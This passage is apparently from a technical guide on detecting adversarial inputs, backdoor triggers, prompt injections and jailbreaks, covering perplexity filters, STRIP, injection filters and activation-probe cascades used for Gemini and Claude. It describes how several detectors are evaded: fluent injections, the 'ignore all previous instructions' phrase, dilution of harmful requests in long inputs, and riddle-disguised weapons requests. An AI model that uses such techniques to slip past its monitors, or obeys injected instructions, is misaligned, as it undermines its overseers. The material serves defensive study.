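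A simpler use of neighbours is to check whether they agree with the classifier. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, look up the training samples closest to an input inside the network and use them to estimate how little support the training data gives a prediction. One way to write this lack of support for a label $j$ is

$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\ell}\#\{\text{neighbours of } x \text{ at layer } \ell \text{ whose label is not } j\}$$

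where $\ell$ runs over the layers. If a network has four layers, the detector looks up 50 neighbours at each, and 180 of the 200 are dogs, then the label "truck" has a score of at least 180. The neighbours are also useful to a human analyst. A list of the most similar known files says more about an alarm than a bare distance does. But the method depends on correct labels in the training data, and planted samples with wrong labels could supply exactly the support that a false prediction needs.

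### Perplexity for text

For text, a language model can supply the density estimate. It gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and perplexity summarises how badly it predicted the whole:

$$\text{PPL}(w_1,\dots,w_n) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice between 20 equally likely tokens. The clean reference is effectively the model's training text, so the operator needs its own reference set only to choose a threshold.

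Perplexity became popular as a defence because of one kind of jailbreak. An optimiser called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) searches for a string of tokens that stops the model from refusing when added to a harmful request. The string is usually gibberish. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested a perplexity filter on such strings, each 20 tokens long. The filter caught all of them and passed every request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain language. The AdvBench result shows that the filter leaves readable requests alone, but also that it does not detect harm. According to the paper, it may flag innocent prompts too.

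The study also tried a windowed version, which scores short stretches of the text separately. This helps because averaging over a long prompt hides a short attack. Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by 20 gibberish tokens at the end with a perplexity of 8,000. The whole prompt's perplexity is only about 36, which many harmless prompts would exceed, while a window over the last 20 tokens gives 8,000. Attackers who optimised for fluent text also found the windowed filter harder to get past.

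Unusual spelling alone can trigger a filter. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) measured perplexity with GPT-2, an early language model. "This film is good" scored 137 and "This film is bad" scored 237, but "This film is goodd" scored 1,045. A filter strict enough to flag this typo will also flag many real users, while a more tolerant filter will let attackers make some similar changes undetected.

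Fluent attacks are a bigger problem. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests of a perplexity filter on emails that Google's Gemini models retrieved while working for a user. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable strings but poorly against one that produced readable text. The example from Jacob and colleagues, a sentence telling a model to ignore its previous instruction, is also ordinary English. Perplexity is still worth computing alongside other checks because it can take almost no extra computation, since a language model already calculates these probabilities when it processes a prompt.

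### Reconstruction

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input to a short code and then tries to rebuild it. If it has trained only on clean images, it should rebuild clean images well and others badly. *MagNet* (2017) uses the error as its suspicion score:

$$E(x) = \|x - \text{ae}(x)\|_p$$

where $\text{ae}(x)$ is the rebuilt image. The exponent $p$ decides what kind of error counts. Changing one pixel by 1 and changing 100 pixels by 0.01 both give an error of 1 if $p = 1$, which adds up the differences. If $p = 2$, which squares them first, the errors are 1 and 0.1. MagNet uses both versions, to cover concentrated and spread-out changes. Its designers trained the autoencoder and set the threshold on normal images only, so this detector really does do without attacks.

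An autoencoder also makes mistakes on clean images, and these can hide a small attack. It tends to blur fine detail, and if this usual error is larger than the attacker's change, the change is hard to detect. MagNet has a second detector that runs the classifier on both the original and the rebuilt image and measures how much the two predictions differ, which can reveal a change too small to notice in the pixels. If neither detector flags the image, MagNet passes the rebuilt version to the classifier, because rebuilding may have removed a small change that the detectors missed.

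*Feature Squeezing* (2017), which introduced a rival detector, includes a test of MagNet at a fixed false positive rate. On MNIST, MagNet caught 95.6% of successful attacks at a false positive rate of 0.4%. On CIFAR-10, it caught only 50.5% at a rate of 1.28%. Attacks on CIFAR-10 can succeed with smaller changes to the image, which may explain much of the gap. In the same study, one version of the CW attack needed an average change of 2.87 (measured with $p = 2$) to fool the MNIST classifier, but only 0.29 for CIFAR-10. Photographs also contain far more detail than digits, which makes them harder for the autoencoder to reconstruct accurately.

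### Altering the input and comparing predictions

Feature squeezing does without the autoencoder. It simplifies the image by a fixed rule and checks whether the classifier changes its mind. One rule reduces the number of shades. If every pixel has to be either black or white, values of 0.30 and 0.40 both become 0, and an attacker's change from one to the other vanishes. Another rule replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, which removes isolated specks. If $g(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to the classes, the score is

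$$s(x) = \|g(x) - g(x_{\text{squeezed}})\|_1$$

which adds up the absolute differences and lies between 0 and 2. For a clean picture of a cat, the classifier might give 90% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", and after squeezing 85% and 15%. The score is then 0.1. For an attacked picture, it might give 5% and 95% before squeezing and 80% and 20% after, for a score of 1.5. The published detector applies two or three rules and takes the largest score.

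| Data | Successful attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 85.94% | 8.33% |

The researchers chose each threshold so that at most 5% of one half of the clean images exceeded it, then measured these rates on the other half. The ImageNet result shows how far the false positive rate can be from 5% when the threshold is based on a few hundred images. They did not use attacks to set the threshold, but they tried several combinations of rules and kept the one that caught the most attacks, so the detection rates are probably slightly too high.

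Detection rates also depend on the mixture of attacks. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught at least 98% of the examples from each of six CW variants, but only 55% from BIM and 21% from FGSM. These two older, simpler attacks evaded detection more often because they make larger changes, which survive the squeezing. Since six of the 11 attacks in the mixture were CW variants, the overall rate of 84.5% mainly reflects performance against CW. In the comparison with MagNet, feature squeezing caught 61.9% of the examples on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 1.28%. It caught more than MagNet on photographs, but MagNet caught many more on digits, where feature squeezing caught 78.8%.

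Backdoors call for the opposite test. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, wanted to catch inputs that carry a trigger without knowing what the trigger looks like. They blend the incoming image with $N$ other clean images, one at a time, and look at how sure the classifier is about each blend. If $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that it gives to class $i$ for blend $n$, the score is the average entropy:

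$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Entropy is 0 if the classifier is certain and 1 if it is split evenly between two classes. STRIP flags an input if $H$ is too low. In one example, the researchers blended a handwritten 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the classifier's predictions varied. When they added the trigger, a small white square, to the same 8 before blending, the classifier labelled every blend as a 7, the attacker's class.

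Feature squeezing flags an input whose prediction changes, and STRIP flags one whose prediction stays the same, because adversarial examples and triggers fool a classifier in different ways. An adversarial example depends on a delicate pattern of changes computed for one particular image. Mild squeezing can destroy the pattern but leaves the image's content recognisable, so the prediction changes for the attacked image and stays the same for a clean one. A trigger works because the classifier has learned during training to respond to it whatever else is in the picture. Blending in a second image makes the original content hard to recognise but leaves the trigger working, so the prediction stays the same for the attacked image and becomes uncertain for a clean one. Neither test can therefore replace the other, because feature squeezing misses a trigger that survives squeezing, and STRIP misses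 an adversarial example whose pattern breaks up in the blends.

The formula measures how unsure the classifier is about each blend, not whether the blends agree with one another. If the classifier confidently assigned five blends to five different digits, they would score 0, just as they would if it confidently assigned all five to the attacker's digit. In practice, the classifier is usually somewhat unsure about a blend of two clean images, but less so when the images are simple. The average entropy of clean inputs was only about 0.2 on MNIST, compared with roughly 1 on CIFAR-10.

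Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on 2,000 clean inputs and 2,000 inputs with a trigger in each of five cases, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. At a 1% false positive rate, STRIP caught 98.15% of the inputs with a small square trigger on MNIST and all of the inputs with triggers in the other four cases. It also worked with a trigger that covered the entire image. The researchers set the threshold without attack examples, by fitting a normal distribution to the entropies of clean inputs.

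That calculation fails at the low false positive rates that rare attacks require. For the MNIST square, clean entropies had a mean of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074. A 0.01% false positive rate would put the threshold 3.72 standard deviations below the mean, at about −0.08. Entropy is never negative, so STRIP would flag nothing. The same happens in the other four cases. The company could set the threshold from the ranks of clean scores instead of a normal distribution, which might work well if it has enough clean inputs. For one CIFAR-10 trigger, the lowest clean entropy was 0.029 and the highest entropy with the trigger was less than 0.00000001, so any threshold between those values would have separated the two groups of images.

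A more basic limitation of STRIP is that it assumes the trigger works on any input. An attacker can train the backdoor to respond only when the trigger appears on, say, an image of an animal. Blending in a picture of a truck may then deactivate the backdoor and make the prediction as uncertain as it would be for a clean image. Gao and colleagues built such a backdoor and concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against it unless the defender already has some inputs with the trigger to study.

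The procedure is not specific to images. Gao and colleagues suggest replacing random words in a text, and *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) describes a general version in which the operator picks an alteration to suit the type of input. The malware company could splice pieces of known clean programs into copies of an incoming file. The copies probably wouldn't run, but they don't need to, because only the classifier processes them. If the classifier still confidently labels the copies benign however much of the file the company replaces, the company should inspect the part that remains. To check for padding with text from office software, the company should instead remove the padding. A file is suspicious if its classification then changes from benign to malicious.

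### How the older detectors compare today

These rates come from tests with different classifiers, attacks and false positive rates. In 2021, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* tested eight detectors against the same attacks on four image datasets. It claimed to be the first experimental comparison of the leading methods. Before that, researchers had mostly compared a new detector with one or two others they had chosen themselves.

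Newer work still uses the detectors from 2017 and 2018 as baselines. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) compares a new detector with four others, labeled MD, FS, MAD and MN. Three of these are probably Mahalanobis distance, feature squeezing and MagNet. If so, Mahalanobis distance caught 95% of PGD examples but only 60% of CW examples, feature squeezing caught 70% and 93%, and MagNet caught 88% and 39%. The new detector caught over 96% of both. The results table omits false positive rates, so it doesn't show how often each detector flags clean inputs. As in 2017, feature squeezing did well against CW and less well against attacks that take repeated gradient steps.

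Running several of the older detectors together can catch more attacks, because each misses different ones, but it also produces more false alarms. Three detectors that each flag 1% of clean inputs will together flag up to 3%. To get back to 1%, the company has to adjust every threshold so that each detector flags fewer inputs.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) introduces a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. Its results are more useful because they cover the classifier and detector together. On CIFAR-10, the classifier alone got 92.5% of clean images right and none of the images attacked with PGD. With the detector set to a 5% false positive rate, the combined system handled 99.3% of the attacked images correctly. Nearly all of that must come from flagging, since the classifier alone got none right. Accuracy on clean images fell by 3.8 points, to 88.7%. The drop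 was smaller than 5 points presumably because some false alarms were on images that the classifier would have got wrong anyway.

A detector can catch almost every attack and still be unusable if it flags too many clean inputs. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes detectors that use a bound on how fast a classifier's output can change as its input changes. They caught at least 98.8% of attacks on ImageNet, with a false positive rate "under 55%". For a service with 1,000,000 inputs a day, a rate near that limit would mean over half a million false alarms daily. The paper assumes that the operator has a good fallback for refused inputs, but few operators could use it that often.

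A 5% false positive rate, the usual choice in this work, would mean about 50,000 false alarms a day for the same service. Many of the tests also used too few clean inputs to measure a rate of 0.01%, and most used attackers who did not try to evade the detector. *Learning to Verify* (2026) tested each detector with attacks that targeted its own score. Detectors based on confidence or network features let through substantially more attacks than the detector the paper proposes.

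For the malware company, cost and coverage matter as much as the published rates. The table leaves out the clean samples that every method needs to set a threshold.

| Score | What it needs | Cost for each input | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Clean activations for each class and a well-chosen bandwidth | A distance to every stored sample of the predicted class | Small changes that land in a dense part of the wrong class |
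| Mahalanobis distance | Class means and a covariance matrix; attack samples to weight several layers | One distance per class and layer, plus a gradient step in the full version | Attacks unlike those used for tuning, such as DeepFool after tuning on FGSM |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Batches of clean samples; attack samples to train the final classifier | Distances to about 100 samples at every layer | Adversarial examples made on another network |
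| Deep nearest neighbours | Correctly labelled clean samples | A neighbour search at each layer | Inputs whose neighbours support the wrong label |
| Perplexity | A language model | Almost nothing if the model reads the text anyway | Fluent injections and jailbreaks |
| Reconstruction error | An autoencoder trained on clean data | One run of the autoencoder | Changes smaller than the autoencoder's usual error |
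| Feature squeezing | Simplifications that leave clean predictions intact | One extra run of the classifier per simplification | Large changes, such as those from FGSM, and triggers that survive squeezing |
| STRIP | Clean inputs to blend in | 10 to 100 extra runs of the classifier | Triggers that work only on some classes, and adversarial examples |

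## Training a detector on examples of attacks

The malware company has examples of attacks that a distance score can't use. Some are old malware files that once got past the classifier, and the company can make more by padding known malware. It can label these files as attacks and ordinary files as clean, then train a second classifier to separate them. The suspicion score is the second classifier's estimated probability that a file is an attack. As before, the company sets the threshold on held-out clean files.

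### Two image detectors from 2017

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small auxiliary network to a hidden layer of an image classifier. They trained the classifier as usual, then attacked every training image, which gave them equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They then froze the classifier's weights and trained the small network to distinguish clean images from attacked ones using the classifier's activations. On CIFAR-10, attaching the network to a middle layer worked best for detecting FGSM and BIM attacks, and attaching it to a later layer worked best for DeepFool.

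For every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 10%, the detector correctly labeled over 90% of the test images as clean or attacked. Half of the images were clean and half were attacked, so this accuracy is the average of the detection rate $d$ and the share of clean images passed, $1-f$. A detector with 90% accuracy could catch 80% of attacks with no false alarms, or catch all of them and flag 20% of clean images.

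Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, built the detector into the classifier by giving it one more output class. A classifier of the ten digits, for example, gets an eleventh class for attacks. They had first tried a statistical test on whole batches, but such a test cannot tell which inputs in a batch are attacks. The training for the extra class goes as follows:

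1. Train an ordinary classifier on clean images.
2. Attack its training images and label every attacked image "attack", whichever method produced it.
3. Train a new classifier on both sets, with two clean images for every attacked one in each batch.
4. Attack the test images using the new classifier, and count how many it puts in the extra class.

On MNIST, the new classifier put over 99% of FGSM examples in the extra class. It caught about 84% of examples from the saliency-map attack, which changes only the few pixels that affect the prediction most. It gave the wrong digit to nearly all of the other 16%. It also put 0.5% of clean digits in the extra class, and its accuracy on clean digits was 98.0% to 98.8%, compared with 99.2% for the original classifier.

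Grosse and colleagues always directed the saliency-map attack at one of the ten digits, whereas FGSM only pushes an image away from its correct class. FGSM may therefore sometimes push an image into the extra class even if the detector has not learned to recognize the attack. This could account for some of the difference between 99% and 84%.

The extra class helped much less with malware. On DREBIN, a collection of Android apps described by yes-or-no features, the saliency-map attack fooled the original classifier on almost every app by changing 2.3 features on average. After training with the extra class, Grosse and colleagues found no increase in robustness, although the attack now had to change up to 5.8 features. They did not check whether the altered apps would still run, so a real attacker would find both classifiers harder to fool than they were in this experiment.

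### The detector learns the attacks in its training set

Grosse and colleagues also trained a detector on FGSM examples alone and tested it on examples from the saliency-map attack. It caught 9.6% of them. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the same amount, so the detector had probably learned to recognise a faint grain over the whole image. The saliency-map attack alters only a few pixels, so it leaves no such grain. A detector trained on saliency-map examples caught 77% of FGSM examples with small changes and 97% of those with larger ones.

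This suggests training on the attack that is harder to detect. Metzen and colleagues found the same on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. A detector trained on FGSM was right on 89% of images when tested on FGSM, but on only 61% when tested on one version of DeepFool. A detector trained on another version of DeepFool was right on at least 81% for each of the five attacks tested. On CIFAR-10, however, detectors trained on DeepFool did badly against other attacks, while those trained on BIM did fairly well against DeepFool. A defender therefore cannot easily tell in advance which attack is best to train on.

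The size of the changes in the training examples also matters. Detectors that Metzen and colleagues trained on small changes usually caught larger ones, but detectors trained on large changes did less well on small ones. Training on small changes can fail, though. On ImageNet, a detector trained on one weak version of BIM did no better than guessing, while a detector trained on a stronger version classified 78% of the same images correctly. The weak attack therefore left a detectable pattern that the first detector had failed to learn.

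According to Metzen and colleagues, whether a detector also works against other attacks depends mainly on whether those attacks change inputs in a consistent way. An attacker trying to avoid the detector has a strong reason to change inputs differently, and the researchers' static detector performed close to chance against such an attack.

### Classifiers and filters for text

Developers usually build a text classifier for jailbreaks or prompt injection by fine-tuning a general language model, which means continuing its training on labelled prompts until it outputs the probability that a prompt is an attack. Jacob and colleagues trained their detectors this way. Unlike a perplexity filter, such a classifier can learn that "ignore the previous instruction" is suspicious even though it is fluent English.

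It can also learn to rely on the phrase too much. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two detectors, DataSentinel and a newer version of PromptGuard, on agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. An agent here is a language model that can call tools, such as an email program. The researchers hid instructions in the text that the tools returned and counted how often the agent carried them out. InjecAgent and AgentDojo are benchmarks for this kind of test, and DataFilter is the researchers' own defence.

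| Defence | InjecAgent: plain instruction | InjecAgent: with "ignore all previous instructions" | AgentDojo: posing as an important message | AgentDojo: with details about the user or model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 34.4% | 38.6% | 42.2% | 42.5% |
| PromptGuard | 33.8% | 0.1% | 25.9% | 35.7% |
| DataSentinel | 34.8% | 37.0% | 36.7% | 36.6% |
| DataFilter | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

PromptGuard stopped nearly every injection that contained the familiar phrase and almost none without it. An attacker loses very little by leaving the phrase out, since injections without it worked on the undefended agent almost as often.

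DataFilter removes the injection and passes on the rest of the text, so the agent can continue with its task. It is a language model, fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, that reads the user's instruction $u$ and the untrusted text $x$ and writes out a clean version. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(x_{\text{clean}} \mid u, x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the filter's parameters and $x_{\text{clean}}$ for the text without the injection. The filter needs the user's instruction because harmless text also contains commands. An email with a to-do list consists of little else, and a user who asks for a summary of it wants the commands kept.

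Wang and colleagues made the training examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions for language models. They used the 19,000 instructions that come with a text to work on, and inserted the instruction from one example into the text of another. They did this in three styles: with nothing added, after a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions", and after a fake answer that made the user's task look finished. In 60% of cases they put the instruction at a random point within the text, and otherwise at the start or end. They also included a clean version of every text, so that the filter would learn to copy clean text unchanged.

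After deleting an injection, early versions of the filter sometimes invented a continuation instead of copying the rest of the text, because language models learn to continue the text they are given. The researchers therefore cut some training texts short to teach the filter to stop where its input ends.

The filter outperforms PromptGuard partly because it was trained on varied injections, including plain ones. All the figures come from its own developers, who report an average loss of usefulness of about 1% and did not test injections built by an optimiser. The filter is also slower than a classifier on long documents, because it has to write out the whole text again instead of outputting a single score.

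The malware company would also lose evidence if the filter quietly deleted injected instructions. If a file contains an instruction to the model that summarises it, somebody probably meant to mislead the company's tools, and the analyst should see that instruction. The company could compare the text before and after filtering and treat any deletion as an alarm, but it would then have to measure how often the filter deletes harmless text.

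### Activation probes

A separate text classifier has to process everything that the main model processes, which takes a lot of computation if the classifier is good. An activation probe avoids most of this computation by using activations that the main model has already computed. For example, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters.

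The simplest probe is linear. If a text has $n$ tokens and $x_j$ is the list of activations for token $j$ at one layer, the probe computes

$$f(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

where $S$ is the text and $w$ is a list of weights learned from labelled examples. Each token gets a score $w^\top x_j$, and the probe averages them. Adding a constant and applying the sigmoid function turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, which the operator compares with a threshold.

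Averaging token scores works badly on long texts for the same reason that it does with perplexity. Suppose each token in a harmful passage scores 8 and every other token scores −1. If 20 harmful tokens appear in a text of 100, the average is 0.8, and a threshold of 0 catches the text. If the same 20 tokens appear in a text of 10,000, the average is about −0.98, close to the −1 of a text with no harmful passage. An attacker can therefore hide a harmful request by surrounding it with enough harmless material.

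Taking the largest token score instead of the average solves this, because the maximum is 8 however long the text is. But it also makes false alarms more likely in longer texts, because every additional token is another chance to exceed the threshold. Suppose that one ordinary token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, independently of the others. A clean text of 1,000 tokens then has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, while one of 900,000 tokens has a 99.99% chance.

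A compromise is to average the scores over short stretches of tokens and take the largest average. A single token then triggers an alarm on its own only if its score is very high, while a harmful passage still produces a high average because it raises the scores of several tokens in a row. The windowed perplexity filter in the previous section works the same way.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

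In January 2026, Kramár, Engels and colleagues reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* how these choices worked on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained probes on the model's activations to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They work at Google DeepMind, which develops the model, and all of the results below are their own.

Cybersecurity is a difficult subject for a detector because legitimate questions resemble attacks. The researchers therefore included what they call hard negatives, such as a request to explain how the 2017 breach of Equifax exploited a known software flaw. Security experts collected and labelled the hard negatives and the short attack prompts. Other data included ordinary chat and programming requests, and conversations that begin harmlessly and become malicious over several turns. The researchers made the long inputs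 by combining requests with whole code repositories, and the benign ones averaged over 900,000 tokens. They put the harmful requests at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

They trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations and used the long inputs only for testing. Activations for long texts take up so much memory that training on them cost 22 times as much. The table shows how often each detector was wrong. The last row is Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the input.

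| Detector | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on short ordinary prompts | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.1% |
| Probe using the highest window average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
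| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The averaging probe caught most short attacks and missed almost every long one. The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, had nearly the same problem. Even if it gives a harmful token 10,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, 20 harmful tokens in a text of 900,000 carry under a fifth of the total weight. The version of the maximum probe in the third row missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless inputs. Other versions raised fewer false alarms, so the false alarms depend on how the probe was trained as well as on its use of the maximum.

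The probe that the researchers chose for further tests combines attention with a window. If $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ its attention weight, the probe computes

$$f(S) = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

which is the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. It did about as well on long inputs as the probe trained on them, without the extra training cost.

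The detector also missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as part of a story. It flagged about 7% of the short hard negatives. Even its 0.7% false positive rate on ordinary short prompts would produce about 7,000 false alarms for a service that receives 1,000,000 inputs a day, far too many to refuse or send to analysts.

A cascade can reduce that number. In a cascade, a cheap detector judges the clear cases and an expensive one judges the rest. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$:

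$$\text{decision}(S) = \begin{cases} \text{pass} & \text{if } f(S) \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < f(S) < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } f(S) \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

If the operator moves the thresholds further apart, the language model judges more inputs and the cost rises. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second detector on about 8% of inputs gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Flash alone. The improvement is plausible, because a language model understands text more broadly than a small probe does. But the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the measured gain in accuracy could be due to chance, while the saving in cost is much clearer.

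"Overall error" here means a weighted average in which false alarms on ordinary prompts count ten times as much as missed attacks. An operator who worried more about missed attacks would choose different thresholds and might prefer a different probe. Google DeepMind says the findings informed probes now running in public versions of Gemini.

### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Anthropic published the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* in the same month. It is designed to stop jailbreaks that would get Claude, the company's language model, to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company's previous system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Because neither classifier processed the whole exchange, attackers could disguise a request so that the prompt and the answer each looked harmless on their own.

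In one example, the user asks in a riddle how to make "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The answer describes making hydrochloric acid in the same terms, so a classifier that sees only the answer has little evidence of what it is about. Another attack scatters pieces of a question through a computer program and tells the model to put them together. The new system scores the answer together with the prompt, continuously while the model is writing. Anthropic first did this with a fine-tuned language model alone, which used 50% more compute than the previous pair of classifiers. It then put a detector that needs less compute in front of that model.

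The final version uses a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score every exchange. If the score exceeds a threshold, a larger classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the exchange too. The system then combines the two:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

where each $z$ is a score before conversion to a probability. The probe never refuses anything by itself, so Anthropic can set its threshold low and accept many false alarms at that stage. The threshold still has to be low enough, because an attack that the probe passes never reaches the larger classifier. If the probe catches 95% of attacks and the combined score catches 95% of those, the system catches about 90%.

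Training a probe to work while the model is still writing raises a difficulty with labels. Each training exchange has a single label, but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. If two exchanges share an opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 50% for the opening, which is wrong in both cases. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$ at position $t$, then give each position a weight in the training loss:

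$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ determines how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores, and the researchers set it to 1. A position with a score of 4 then has about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −2. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty if it gives the harmful part a high score. In a harmless exchange, any position with a high score gets a large weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

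The researchers compared the probe with fine-tuned classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to jailbreak the model. They set each detector's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed and almost matched the classifier based on Haiku 4.5, although it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. Combining the two worked better than either alone. The probe's and classifier's scores were less similar than those of two fine-tuned classifiers, which suggests that the probe uses different information and catches some attacks that the classifier misses. The researchers chose the combination weights using the same test data, so the measured gain may be slightly too large.

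Anthropic then ran the full system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, a trial that runs alongside the live service. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. At these rates, a service with 1,000,000 exchanges a day would make about 55,000 calls to the classifier and 500 refusals. The flagged queries may include real attacks, so the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%. The trial does not show how many attacks the system missed.

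Anthropic compared four of its own systems. The computation is relative to the previous system, which counts as 100%.

| System | Relative computation | Production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Previous input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one second | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier second | 3.5% | 0.050% |

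The 3.5% is the new system's computation as a share of the old system's, not of Claude's. Anthropic originally reported that the old classifiers added 23% to the model's computation. If that also holds for the version in this comparison, the new system adds less than 1%, but the paper doesn't give this figure. Anthropic compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% it first reported for the old system, but the old system's rate in the 3.5% comparison was only 0.073%.

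Most of the saving comes from the first stage, which uses almost no compute. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the small classifier in the third system uses about a third of a unit and sends about 10% of exchanges on to the larger one, so the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. A probe that uses almost no compute and sends on 5.5% brings the average down to about 0.055, one eighth as much, which agrees with the saving that Anthropic reports. The final system refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it, but people hired to break all four systems found the fewest serious weaknesses per attempt in it. All of these figures are Anthropic's own, and Cunningham and colleagues tested robustness only on exchanges related to weapons of mass destruction.

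### Asking the model to classify first

Google DeepMind and Anthropic each trained probes for one subject. A company that wants to catch every kind of malicious prompt must handle more varied inputs, and probes have often done poorly on unfamiliar data. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites earlier work in which probes scored over 98% on familiar kinds of data but had learned to rely on trigger words and failed on other data. The paper tests a method that uses few resources to help probes work better on unfamiliar data.

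After the model has processed the user's text, the operator adds a 29-token instruction to start the response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe takes the activations at the end of this instruction as input. The operator then removes the instruction from the model's memory so that it doesn't change the answer to the user. This method adds little computation because the model doesn't have to process the user's text again.

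David and Fomin, who work for the company Zenity, used 13 public datasets, nine of which contain attacks. They trained each probe on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out. To find out which part of the instruction helped, they also tried asking the model to classify the input as "A" or "B" without explaining the letters. The detection rates in the table are averages over the nine datasets with attacks, at a 1% false positive rate.

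| Model | AUROC gain in points, A/B | AUROC gain in points, malicious/benign | Detection rate, no instruction | Detection rate, A/B | Detection rate, malicious/benign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6 | 3.8 | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2.7 | 3.2 | 18% | 35% | 42% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 1.2 | 0.6 | 30% | 34% | 35% |

The meaningless labels improved AUROC about as much as the meaningful ones. At a 1% false positive rate, however, the meaningless labels lowered the Llama probe's detection rate, while the meaningful ones raised it by about 20 points.

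Results varied widely between datasets. With the meaningful labels, the Llama probe caught 94% of attacks in AdvBench but only about 31% in one dataset of prompt injections. On another dataset, the Qwen probe's detection rate fell from 15% to 0.5%. The instruction also helped probes that combine scores from many tokens, as the Gemini probes do, but usually less. Even the best average in the table means missing about half of the attacks in an unfamiliar dataset, at a false positive rate already too high for most services. David and Fomin tested only chat prompts, not tool outputs or conversations with several turns.

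### When to train a detector

A trained detector is most useful when attacks and clean samples look equally ordinary. A question about how the Equifax breach worked and a request for help with a similar break-in are both fluent English about the same subject. Perplexity would not separate them, and a distance score might place both close to known security questions. A classifier trained on labelled examples of each is much more likely to tell them apart. Developers have to choose the clean examples as carefully as the attacks, because a detector trained with cyberattacks as the attacks and cookery questions as the clean examples could get a high score by flagging everything about computers.

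If the company has few attack examples, or expects attackers to change their methods soon, a distance score is safer because it does not depend on what earlier attacks looked like. However, the best distance scores in the previous section did use some attack examples for tuning. Distance scores also don't always work. Grosse and colleagues tried simple outlier detectors on single inputs, and many could not handle so many features, which is one reason they trained the classifier to detect attacks instead.

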